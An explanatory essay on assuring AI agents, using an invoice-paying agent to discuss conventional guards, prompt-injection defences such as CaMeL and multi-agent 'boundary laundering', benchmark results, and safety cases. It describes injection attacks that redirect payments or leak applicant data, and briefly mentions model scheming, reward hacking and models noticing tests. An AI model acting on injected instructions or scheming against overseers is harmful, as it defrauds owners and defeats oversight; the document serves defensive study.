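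If the invoice agent's guard stops 20 valid payments a day, clerks need about an hour to review them at three minutes each. The agent also proposes about one wrong payment a day, so a clerk who approves everything the guard stops will be right 20 times out of 21. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. If the clerks release 1 in 20 of the wrong payments that the guard has stopped, the company sends a wrong payment every 20 days. That is 1 in 20,000 payments, five times the owner's limit. The clerks are then the weakest part of the system, and improving the guard would not help.

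The owner can avoid this by not giving clerks a button to override the guard. Someone who thinks the guard has stopped a valid payment would correct the underlying record, with a second person's approval, and submit the payment again. The owner could also add exceptions to the guard's rules so that it raises fewer alarms, but each one makes the program longer and the claim that it is possibly perfect harder to defend.

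### When the guard needs a model too

Bloomfield and Rushby extend this reasoning to AI as a whole, arguing that developers should trust learned models as little as possible and rely on conventional guards wherever they can. They contrast this with trying to show that the model itself is trustworthy, using evidence such as training data and test results. Bosch and colleagues found a similar division among the organisations they studied, which established trust in generative AI through four kinds of approach: containment, operational, engineering and statistical.

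The main advantage of a conventional guard is that its designers don't need to foresee how the model will go wrong. For example, a payment guard blocks a transfer to an unapproved account whether the cause is a misread scan, a fraudster or something nobody anticipated.

The main objection is that a guard needs information about its surroundings that often only another learned model can provide. A drone can get its position from conventional navigation equipment, but a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, signs and other vehicles. Emergency braking can work without AI, but it is crude and covers only some of the hazards. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways ones at junctions. The City of San Francisco has also reported dozens of incidents of robotaxis obstructing emergency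 services, which a collision detector would not prevent.

Learned perception can fail even when the sensors work. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle, other and unknown, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have failed too.

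General-purpose language models are harder to guard because the guard would have to understand the purpose of a request. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model that rewrites a text. It may be helping someone who writes in a second language or helping someone plagiarise, and the text may be the same in both cases. They conclude that general rules built into guards for such models cannot provide assurance, and recommend that developers instead give the builders of specific applications the means to add their own guards.

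A learned guard also loses the mathematical advantage of a simple one, because nobody can plausibly call it perfect. The owner has to measure how often the guard and the agent fail together, as with any two models, and this is slow when failures are rare. If the agent processes 1,000 invoices a day and makes 1 mistake in 1,000, collecting 100 of its mistakes takes about 100 days. If the guard misses 5 of them, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 20,000 invoices.

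Learned guards are more useful in front of a simple guard than in place of one. Nuclear power stations usually have a control system for ordinary operation, a limitation system that steps in when the plant drifts out of its normal range, and a shutdown system that must work. Engineers don't rely on the limitation system for safety, but it makes shutdowns rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways of arranging guards around AI components, and all the ones they favour have a conventional backup as the last line of defence. A company could use a second model to query odd invoices before they reach the payment guard, which would reduce alarms without strengthening the safety claim.

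A developer can also change the task until a conventional guard is good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track, where it has no other traffic to recognise. The owner of the invoice agent could let it pay only for goods that match an existing order and a delivery record from the warehouse, and send all other invoices to clerks. The guard then never has to judge whether a supplier's explanation is convincing. If one invoice in ten falls outside those rules, the clerks will spend about five hours a day on them.

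## Design patterns for agents that read untrusted data

A payment guard keeps money from going to an unapproved account, but the invoice agent also reads email, looks up records and replies to suppliers. A fraudster who can put text in front of the agent may try to steer any of these actions. For example, the agent could be tricked into sending one supplier another supplier's prices.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and outside data, such as the contents of an invoice, as one stream of text with no reliable boundary between them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025), the programmer who named the attack, compares it to SQL injection, in which a database runs text from an outsider as if it were a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data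 to the database separately, but Willison writes that nobody knows a reliable way to do the same for a language model.

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads, or filter them out beforehand, but the published success rates of these defences tend to fall when testers adapt their attacks to them. Engineers who use design patterns assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and they limit the consequences.

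### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They describe six ways to restrict an agent that does a particular job. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

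An *action selector* chooses actions from a fixed list and never sees their results. The invoice agent might answer a supplier's email by sending the payment status, sending a change-of-address form or forwarding the message to a clerk. An attacker who writes the email can at worst make the agent pick the wrong action. But the agent can't do any task that depends on an action's results, including reading an invoice.

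An agent that uses *plan-then-execute* commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. Text that it reads later can change the content of an action but cannot add or replace one. If the plan is to read today's calendar and email it to the boss, a malicious calendar entry can change the wording of the email but not who receives it. The pattern rules out tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds, such as "do whatever this email asks".

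*Map-reduce* gives each document to a separate copy of the model that has no tools and may return only a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches a set of files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. An attacker who writes a malicious file can only get it counted as an invoice, which they could also do by supplying a real invoice. This pattern doesn't suit tasks that require comparing the full text of several documents.

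*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an agent built from two models. A planning model uses the tools but never receives untrusted text, and a reading model processes that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reading model's answers in named slots. The planning model can write "pay the amount in slot 1" without knowing the amount, and the software fills it in when the action runs. Injected text therefore cannot determine which action the agent takes, but the planning model also can't change its approach based on a document's contents.

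With *code-then-execute*, the planning model writes a complete program before anything reads the untrusted data. The program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle more tasks than a fixed list of actions, and software can check each step as it runs. The pattern still can't handle tasks whose steps nobody can write in advance.

*Context minimisation* removes text that the model no longer needs. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's message, and writes its answer from the query's results. The model therefore doesn't see the instruction when it writes the answer, but it also can't reply to anything else in the message.

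How much usefulness an agent loses to these patterns depends on its job. In one of the ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the safest design for a programming agent shows it only a strictly formatted description of outside code, with method names limited to perhaps 30 characters. The agent therefore works without the explanations and examples that human programmers rely on. The email assistant in another case study loses little, because its choice of actions rarely needs to depend on what an email says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat.

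### CaMeL, and one payment traced through it

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes CaMeL, an implementation of the code-then-execute pattern. The paper also describes a weakness in the dual LLM pattern. In the example that Willison reproduces, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes cannot add an action to the plan, but can make the model that reads them return a different address. The assistant then sends the document to a stranger.

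CaMeL therefore adds a third component, an interpreter, which is an ordinary program that runs the planning model's code line by line. It records where every value came from and who may see it, and applies a rule before each action.

Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay today's invoice from a supplier, Harlow Paper, if it is within the order. The planning model sees only this request and a description of the tools, and writes something like this:

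```
invoice = read_invoice("Harlow Paper", "today")
total   = reading_model("Find the total", invoice, format=money)
account = reading_model("Find the bank account", invoice, format=account_number)
order   = open_order("Harlow Paper")
if total <= order.amount:
    send_payment("Harlow Paper", account, total)
```

The interpreter runs the program and fills in the values. The reading model's output must follow a set format, so it can contain an account number but not a paragraph of instructions. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the payment against rules the owner wrote.

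| Value | Origin | Owner's rule for payments |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | The clerk's request | Must come from the request |
| Total | The invoice, through the reading model | May come from an invoice if it is no more than the open order |
| Bank account | The invoice, through the reading model | Must be on the confirmed list for that supplier, unless the clerk typed it |

An honest invoice for $840 against an order for $900 passes all three rules, and the agent pays it. Suppose instead that the invoice contains hidden text that causes the reading model to return a fraudster's account number. The program does not change, because the planning model wrote it without seeing the invoice. The interpreter has recorded that the account number came from the invoice, finds that it is not on Harlow Paper's list, and stops the payment for a clerk to examine. If the clerk had typed the same number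 into the request, the interpreter would have accepted it, because the decision depends on where the number came from as well as the number itself.

This arrangement also improves privacy, because the company that runs the planning model never sees the invoices. Reading is easier than planning, so the owner could run a smaller reading model on its own computers.

### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. The first is *control-flow integrity*, which means that the agent's actions stay within a plan determined only by the user's request and other trusted information. The second is that CaMeL enforces the owner's rules on each action, using the recorded origins of the values involved. Untrusted data can still decide which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it cannot add a branch. For example,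 if the plan withholds payment when an invoice exceeds the order, a supplier can trigger that branch by raising the total.

Neither part guarantees that the content is right. If Harlow Paper delivered $840 worth of goods against an order for $900, hidden text could cause the reading model to output $900, and the payment would pass every rule. A false statement in a supplier's email can end up in the agent's summary of a dispute. The guarantee also holds only if the request itself is trustworthy. If a clerk pastes a stranger's text into the request, the agent treats that text as the company's instructions.

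The owner also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Every new tool for the invoice agent needs a rule, and every supplier who changes banks produces an exception. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this work as an important limitation, and they expect users to tire of approving exceptions. As with the payment guard, a clerk who approves exceptions without looking removes the protection. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he is "deeply nervous" about anything that makes ordinary users think about security policies.

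The guarantee also depends on the interpreter recording origins correctly, which is difficult. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in how CaMeL's interpreter does this. For example, a program might set a public note to "rich" and change it to "poor" if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the note as depending on the secret, yet anyone who reads the note learns that the balance is high. CaMeL also reruns a failed program from outside the interpreter, and each rerun can leak a little more. Inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text could cause the interpreter to treat it as trusted. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that would rule out such gaps, and its designers called formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists features of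 Python that make programs hard to analyse before they run, even in CaMeL's restricted version of the language.

### Security and tasks completed on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) describes a benchmark for agents that handle email, banking, Slack messages and travel bookings. It has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, each of which pairs a task with an attack hidden in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks were counted as successful in that evaluation. One was a payment that a document dictated, which CaMeL's designers had placed outside its scope. The other was a false alarm, because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word and the scoring rule matched the quoted text.

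Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its rules switched on and off. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which runs on an interpreter. They used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the interpreter's tracking is correct. Each system attempted each of 16 tasks three times. Some of the CaMeL runs under attack did not finish, so the last column counts only the runs that did.

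| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, rules off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, rules on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, rules on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |
| Randori, rules on | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| Randori, rules on | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |

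Switching on CaMeL's rules stopped every attack but roughly halved the number of tasks completed. With only 16 different tasks, the margin of error on each completion rate is more than 20 percentage points. Garby and colleagues report a similar drop for another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 tasks on the Slack part of the benchmark without its rules and 8 with them. TypeGuard's designers observed that many of the tasks require data flows that no secure rule would allow.

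Some of the lost banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which is close to the invoice agent's routine work. Randori recovers part of this loss through *endorsement*, which lets the planning model mark a particular untrusted value as trusted in the program before anything reads the data. Without endorsement, Randori with MiMo-v2.5 completed 26 tasks instead of 31. The two attacks that succeeded against Randori, both with GPT-5.2, exploited endorsement in the same task, where the agent had to pay a bill according to a file that the attacker had replaced. Tracking where data came from cannot distinguish a forged bill from a real one if the user has asked the agent to pay whatever bill is in the file. The invoice owner's list of confirmed accounts would help here because it does not depend on the file.

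Peters-Gill and colleagues compared CaMeL agents with undefended agents. They split AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents under a coordinator and ran 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. The CaMeL agents used no rules, so the results show the effect of control-flow integrity alone.

| Model | Tasks completed, undefended, no attack | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, each agent on CaMeL |
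|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Flash Lite's low rate without the defense may reflect limited ability more than caution, since a model that completes only about a quarter of its ordinary tasks will probably fail at many of an attacker's too.

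Even without rules, CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of 112 usable professional tasks, the average loss was 21.6 percentage points, but only 13.4 for the two strongest models. This is partly because the planning model has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output to the benchmark. The smaller loss for the strongest models suggests that better models will have less trouble with this, but better planning won't recover tasks that the rules forbid.

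AgentDojo may also understate the loss. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on a different kind of defence, describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks emphasise planning during the task and include helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that treats all outside text as data will tend to do badly on such tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) combines it with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

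### When one agent instructs another

Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the multi-agent test crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applicants. One agent read the database, where the researchers had planted an instruction, and another sent messages. The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

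Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They prove that, under mild assumptions, it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data. For some user request, that data will shape an agent's plan, even if each agent is secure alone. A rule in the messaging agent probably would not have helped, because the outsider's address would have looked like part of the user's request.

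Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering it. The other carries data with a record of its origins, and the receiving agent's planning model is never given this data. With multi-CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models. The change reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

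### Deployments in 2026

According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), researchers had converged by June 2026 on enforcing security outside the model, with fixed rules that control what the agent may do. Companies had started to offer this to developers. On 20 May, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, now included a system called FIDES as an experimental feature.

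FIDES gives each piece of content two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for how confidential it is. When the agent combines several pieces, the result takes the strictest label of each kind. By default, the main model sees only a reference to untrusted text, and a separate model without tools reads the text. Developers can instead let the main model read everything. Untrusted text can then influence which actions it chooses, so the only protection comes from the rules that block sensitive actions.

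Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows how confidentiality labels prevent leaks even when nobody is attacking. Alex asks an agent to answer his email, which includes a preview of the quarterly sales from Priya and a message from Marco. The labels allow only Alex and Priya to read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco to read Marco's. A reply based on both emails may go only to people allowed to read both, so the agent cannot send it to Marco without approval. Similarly, the invoice agent could not mention one supplier's prices in a reply to another.

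Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental support for such labels to Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line assistant, though not yet for all its tools. GitHub's server labels content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This rule is simple to apply, but text that a colleague copies from a public website into a private repository would count as trusted.

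GitHub uses a coarser form of separation for Agentic Workflows, its service for running agents on software projects. InfoQ (2026) reports that the agents run in temporary, isolated environments and have read-only access by default. They can make changes only through a controlled channel, such as a proposed edit that somebody can review. GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes that an attacker may take over some components, and limits what each component could do.

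None of these is a full version of CaMeL. The security company Sophos states, in an undated post, that no production-grade implementation exists.

### Reviewing a design instead of estimating a rate

In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, undefended GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 protected by multi-CaMeL each had no successful attacks in 949. Both results would put the true success rate below about 0.3% if attackers drew their attempts at random from the benchmark, but attackers look for whatever works. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the undefended score may reflect only the attacks the benchmark contains, and in larger tests adaptive attackers have broken every leading model. The protected agent's score also has an explanation in its design, which holds regardless of the attacks the testers tried.

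A reviewer can examine that reason without estimating how often attacks succeed. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of AgentDojo's 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks, the attack needs an action that a program for the task would never contain. For example, a program that summarises recent transactions has no line that sends money, however persuasive the hidden text. The reviewer can establish this by reading the program alone. For the other 47 pairs, the reviewer has to examine the rules as well.

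The separation can fail if the plan is too permissive. When Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions exactly, the planning model sometimes wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. With the rules turned off, an attacker who controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions.

A design pattern is therefore a good surrogate measure if the product matches the design, which is hard to check. Bloomfield and Rushby rank the mechanisms that make a system follow its architecture among the hardest engineering problems in computer science, and want developers to use only well-tested ones. CaMeL's interpreter was new, and its gaps were in details that a diagram of the design would not show. But the interpreter is small enough for engineers to test or prove correct.

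A reviewer of the invoice agent would look for every path by which untrusted text could reach the planning model, including error messages and requests from other agents. The reviewer would also confirm that each data source has a label and each action has a rule. In Microsoft's current release, an unlabeled tool counts as trusted and public, so one omission can undo the protection without a visible error.

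Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes a demonstration that Noma Security published in July 2026, in which a message on a public project steered one of GitHub's agents. The agent had permission to read other repositories, including private ones, and to post public comments. GitHub's architecture lets an owner withhold those permissions, so a reviewer has to check the particular agent's permissions as well as the description of the architecture.

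Paying an invoice takes the same steps every time, so an engineer could write the program once, and the owner of the invoice agent would not need a planning model. A language model would only read invoices. This would make the review much easier, because the reviewer would have just a few dozen lines of code and a short list of rules to read.

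## Combining the evidence in a safety case

The owner of the invoice agent now has records of how the vendor built the payment guard, an account of how it trained the agent, test results, and a design that keeps the agent away from the bank. No single item shows that the agent is safe to use. A safety case combines such evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The car industry and healthcare have since adopted them.

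A safety case has a claim at the top, such as "this agent sends fewer than 1 wrong payment in 100,000". Engineers split this claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result or a review record. In the argument, they explain why the evidence supports each narrower claim and why those claims together establish the top one. They also record defeaters, which are doubts that would break a step of the argument if they proved true.

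According to Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, best practice is to take each hazard in turn, state what dealing with it adequately would mean, and then identify the evidence that somebody has done so. Readers can then see what each piece of evidence is for, which is hard to tell from a folder of certificates.

### A sketch for the invoice agent

The owner's top claim might be that the agent sends fewer than 1 wrong payment in 100,000 when it pays only this company's suppliers and only through the guard. The narrower claims below use the illustrative figures from the pilot.

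| Claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner knows the ways a payment can go wrong | A list of hazards that clerks and a fraud investigator reviewed | A fraud that nobody listed |
| The agent proposes a wrong payment on 27 invoices in 10,000 | Test: a count on real invoices | The vendor has changed the model since |
| Training did not teach the agent to alter the order file | Training record: reviewers read a sample of high-scoring attempts | The reviewers missed a hack |
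| The guard stops wrong proposals | Process record: a reviewer traced every rule to the code. Test: the guard stopped all of 1,000 wrong proposals | The rules leave something out |
| The agent can pay only through the guard | Design review and a list of the agent's permissions | Somebody gives the agent a new tool |

The owner still has to explain why these claims together support the top claim. A wrong payment happens only when the agent proposes one and the guard misses it, so the owner can multiply the agent's rate of wrong proposals by the share of them that the guard misses, provided that the 1,000 test proposals resemble the agent's real mistakes. The owner can count the agent's wrong proposals to get the first rate, but the guard has missed nothing so far, so the owner has to estimate the second from the process record and the tests together.

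### Process and tests in one formula

Let *q* be the probability, judged from the process record alone, that the guard has no flaw that would let a wrong payment through. If it has one, it misses an unknown share *y* of wrong proposals. In testing, the guard stops all *n* test proposals.

A flawless guard always passes. A flawed one passes with probability (1 − *y*)^*n*. After the tests, the probability that the guard is flawed is therefore

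(1 − *q*)(1 − *y*)^*n* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *y*)^*n*]

Multiplying this by *y* gives the expected failure rate. Since the owner doesn't know *y*, the cautious course is to assume whichever value makes the result worst:

worst-case rate = maximum over *y* of (1 − *q*) *y* (1 − *y*)^*n* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *y*)^*n*]

The maximum exists because the most worrying flaw is of intermediate size. With *q* = 0.9 and 1,000 tests, a guard that misses 1 wrong proposal in 100 would almost certainly have failed a test. One that misses 1 in 100,000 would probably have passed them all, but it would do little damage. The worst case is a guard that misses about 1 in 1,000, which has a 37% chance of passing every test and gives an expected rate of about 4 in 100,000.

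This is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues designed for experts who can state one or two probabilities with some conviction but cannot describe everything they believe about a failure rate. The method fills in the rest as pessimistically as the stated probabilities allow. The formula is a special case of a result in their 2011 paper, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

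| Belief that the guard is flawless (*q*) | Worst-case rate after 1,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to reach 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 in 100,000 | 110,000 |
| 0.5 | 28 in 100,000 | 28,000 |
| 0.9 | 4 in 100,000 | 3,900 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 in 100,000 | 370 |

Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 improves the result as much as running seven times as many tests. The tests are the same in every row, so a vendor can get a better figure just by claiming more confidence in its own engineering. Only validated process evidence, meaning a record of how often guards built this way turned out to have flaws, can support one value of *q* over another. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to past projects, ten comparable guards that all proved flawless would justify a *q* of about 0.92. But the vendor can observe only that a guard has not failed yet, which is weaker evidence than knowing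 it is flawless, and an auditor's certificate does not provide a value for *q*.

The worst-case rate also gives only the chance of failure on a single proposal. In ten years the guard would have to stop about 10,000 wrong proposals. Applying a rate of 4 in 100,000 to each one separately gives about a 67% chance of stopping them all. The true worst-case chance for *q* = 0.9 is about 93%, because most of the doubt is about whether a flaw exists, and that doesn't change from one proposal to the next. Bishop and colleagues warn against applying the single-proposal rate this way, since the most pessimistic assumption for one question is not the most pessimistic for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of running without failure directly.

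### Perfection for a guard, a small rate for a model

Everything above depends on *q* being greater than zero. That is reasonable for the guard, since a program so simple may be perfect, as Littlewood and Rushby argued. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would be more comfortable saying this about a simple program than saying that a complex system surely contains faults and will eventually fail, but has an extremely small failure rate.

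A learned model fits only the second description, because nobody can trace its weights to requirements. The invoice agent has also made wrong proposals, so its *q* is zero.

Suppose the vendor of another model claims 90% confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 tasks, but doesn't claim that it is perfect. The pessimistic reading is a 90% chance that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is higher. After 1,000 clean tests, the worst-case rate is about 14 in 100,000, which is the claimed 10 plus the 4 that remained in the guard's case. After 100,000 clean tests, it is just over 10 in 100,000. More testing removes the doubt about the claim but never brings the worst-case rate below the claimed rate. If the vendor had instead claimed 90% confidence that the model is perfect, 100,000 clean tests would bring the worst-case rate down to about 4 in 10 million.

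Bishop and colleagues concede that this is too pessimistic, because most people who had watched a system succeed a million times would lower their estimate of its failure rate. An expert could fix this by also stating the probability that the failure rate is below some much smaller number. But people are very poor at judging such extreme probabilities, so the extra figure might not be very useful.

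A small assumed rate does no harm if it is far below the owner's limit. With *q* = 0.9, the agent's 27 wrong proposals in 10,000 and the guard's 4 misses in 100,000 multiply to about 1 wrong payment in 10 million, a hundredth of the owner's limit. The risk therefore lies in the right-hand column of the table, not in the arithmetic, and the same method can handle it. Before the system has run, someone who is 99% sure of the whole safety case has to allow for a 1% chance that the system fails every time.

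After a supervised month of 30,000 correct payments, that 1% doubt would add only about 1 in 10 million to the worst-case expected rate of wrong payments. If the owner thought the safety case was as likely to be wrong as right, the same month would still bring that rate to just under 1 in 100,000. The expected rate averages over the cases where the argument is right and where it is wrong, so it is a weaker statement than 95% confidence in the limit. The calculation also assumes that the clerks notice every wrong payment and that fraudsters behave the same way next month.

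### When a second argument lowers confidence

Assessors often want two separate arguments for the same claim, so that one can still support it if the other fails. A vendor might offer both a test run with no failures and a formal proof that the guard follows its written rules. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much a second argument adds to confidence in the claim.

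In one example, two lines of argument, or legs, supported the claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The first was a series of tests judged by an oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. The second was a mathematical verification of the program against its specification. The oracle or the specification might be wrong, and an assessor who doubts one has reason to doubt the other, because both come from the same understanding of the task.

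In one of their examples, each leg alone left a doubt of 12%, and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, as if they were independent, would have given 1.4%. The benefit of having two legs shrank as the doubts about the oracle and the specification became more closely linked.

Another example gave a result that surprised them:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
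| Successful verification only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The verification raises confidence on its own, but adding it to the test results multiplies the doubt nearly ninety times. This happens because, in this example, the program is nearly 120 times more likely to pass verification if the specification is wrong. If the specification is right, the assessor gives the program less than a 1% chance of passing, because few programs are perfect. If it is wrong, Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that every program passes. The pass therefore raises the assessor's doubt about the specification from 0.03% to nearly 4%. When the specification is wrong, the oracle is almost always wrong too, so the 10,006 clean tests lose most of their value.

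If guards of this kind rarely pass a formal proof at the first attempt, the owner of the invoice agent might reason the same way on hearing that this one did. The written rules may be so loose that any guard would satisfy them. If the testers also used those rules to decide which proposals were wrong, the clean test results would be suspect too.

Littlewood and Wright note that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real assessors would run into the effect. They also looked for the reverse case, in which good test results lower the confidence gained from a successful verification, and found none. Their work does show that adding to an argument can weaken it, whereas a system that needs only one of its two components to work is at least as reliable as the better one. The owner's best protection is to have clerks who have never read the guard's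 rules decide the correct answers for the tests.

### Safety cases from AI developers and institutes

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models write safety cases, both for their own decisions and for regulators. In the same year the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic, and its researchers have since published sketches and templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues.

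Safety cases for AI commonly use inability arguments and control arguments. An inability argument is that a model could not cause a particular harm even if it tried, and it usually rests on tests of what the model can do. A control argument is that safeguards around the model would stop the harm. The owner's case for the invoice agent is mostly a control argument, since the agent can plainly propose a wrong payment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats inability arguments as a departure from traditional safety engineering, in which engineers reason about how parts fail.

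OpenAI's September guidelines called safety cases for training runs an "aspirational north star", and in November the company reported that it had introduced them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before employees can use a model outside research, and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more systems, the safety case has to depend more on the model's own conduct. OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the isolation, which is a direct search for defeaters. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the September proposal would be enough but thought that full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

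*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a worked safety case for AI agents inside a company it calls RobotCorp, and lists the case's doubts. The case builds on an inability case from Google DeepMind. Under that argument, an agent needs certain abilities to do harm covertly, such as stealth (acting without its overseers noticing) and situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its surroundings). If tests show that a model lacks one of these necessary abilities, it cannot carry out the harm. The RobotCorp case adds control mechanisms and other safeguards so that it doesn't depend on inability alone.

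The writers collected defeaters by reviewing those in the inherited case and looking for more as they drafted. They sorted them into doubts about control, inability and the structure of the argument. One defeater is that two of the inability claims rest on the same method of indirect testing, so a fault in that method would undermine both. Littlewood and Wright analysed this weakness.

Another defeater is that the writers may not have identified all the remaining risks, because employees who work with the agents for a long time may change their own behaviour in unforeseeable ways. The writers rate this doubt as high, leave it open, and concede that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve it. They say that many of the defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument alone but matter less in a case that also relies on safeguards, and that an open defeater doesn't mean the case will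 fail. That is fair, but the case then depends more on the safeguards, each of which needs its own evidence.

Feakins and colleagues sketch a different layout. Their top claim is that an advanced AI system does not lead to catastrophe. Under it are two hazards, a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction and a model that deceives its developers about its aims. For each hazard, they ask what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards, and attach existing research as evidence. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming (covert pursuit of a model's own aims) from over 10% to under 1% in tests. The risk that remains is residual risk, which a named person has to accept or spend more to reduce. An obvious defeater is that some of the models suspected they were being tested, so the rate in real use could be higher than 1%.

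### Objections to safety cases

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons that it is. Safety engineers have long worried about this and call the result "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues report a related criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They also report that Bowen and colleagues take safety cases to mean that a developer needs one compelling argument and can then stop testing.

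Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms fit AI safety cases better than the original kind. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system retires, so writing it is a way of gathering evidence. Most AI safety cases are written at release to explain why tests found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made while designing it, not because test flights didn't crash. They also criticize a published template that uses test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no reasoning in between. OpenAI's staged reviews partly address the complaint about timing. They don't remove the bias, so the list of defeaters matters more than how polished the argument is, and a list that marks every doubt as resolved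 is a reason for suspicion.

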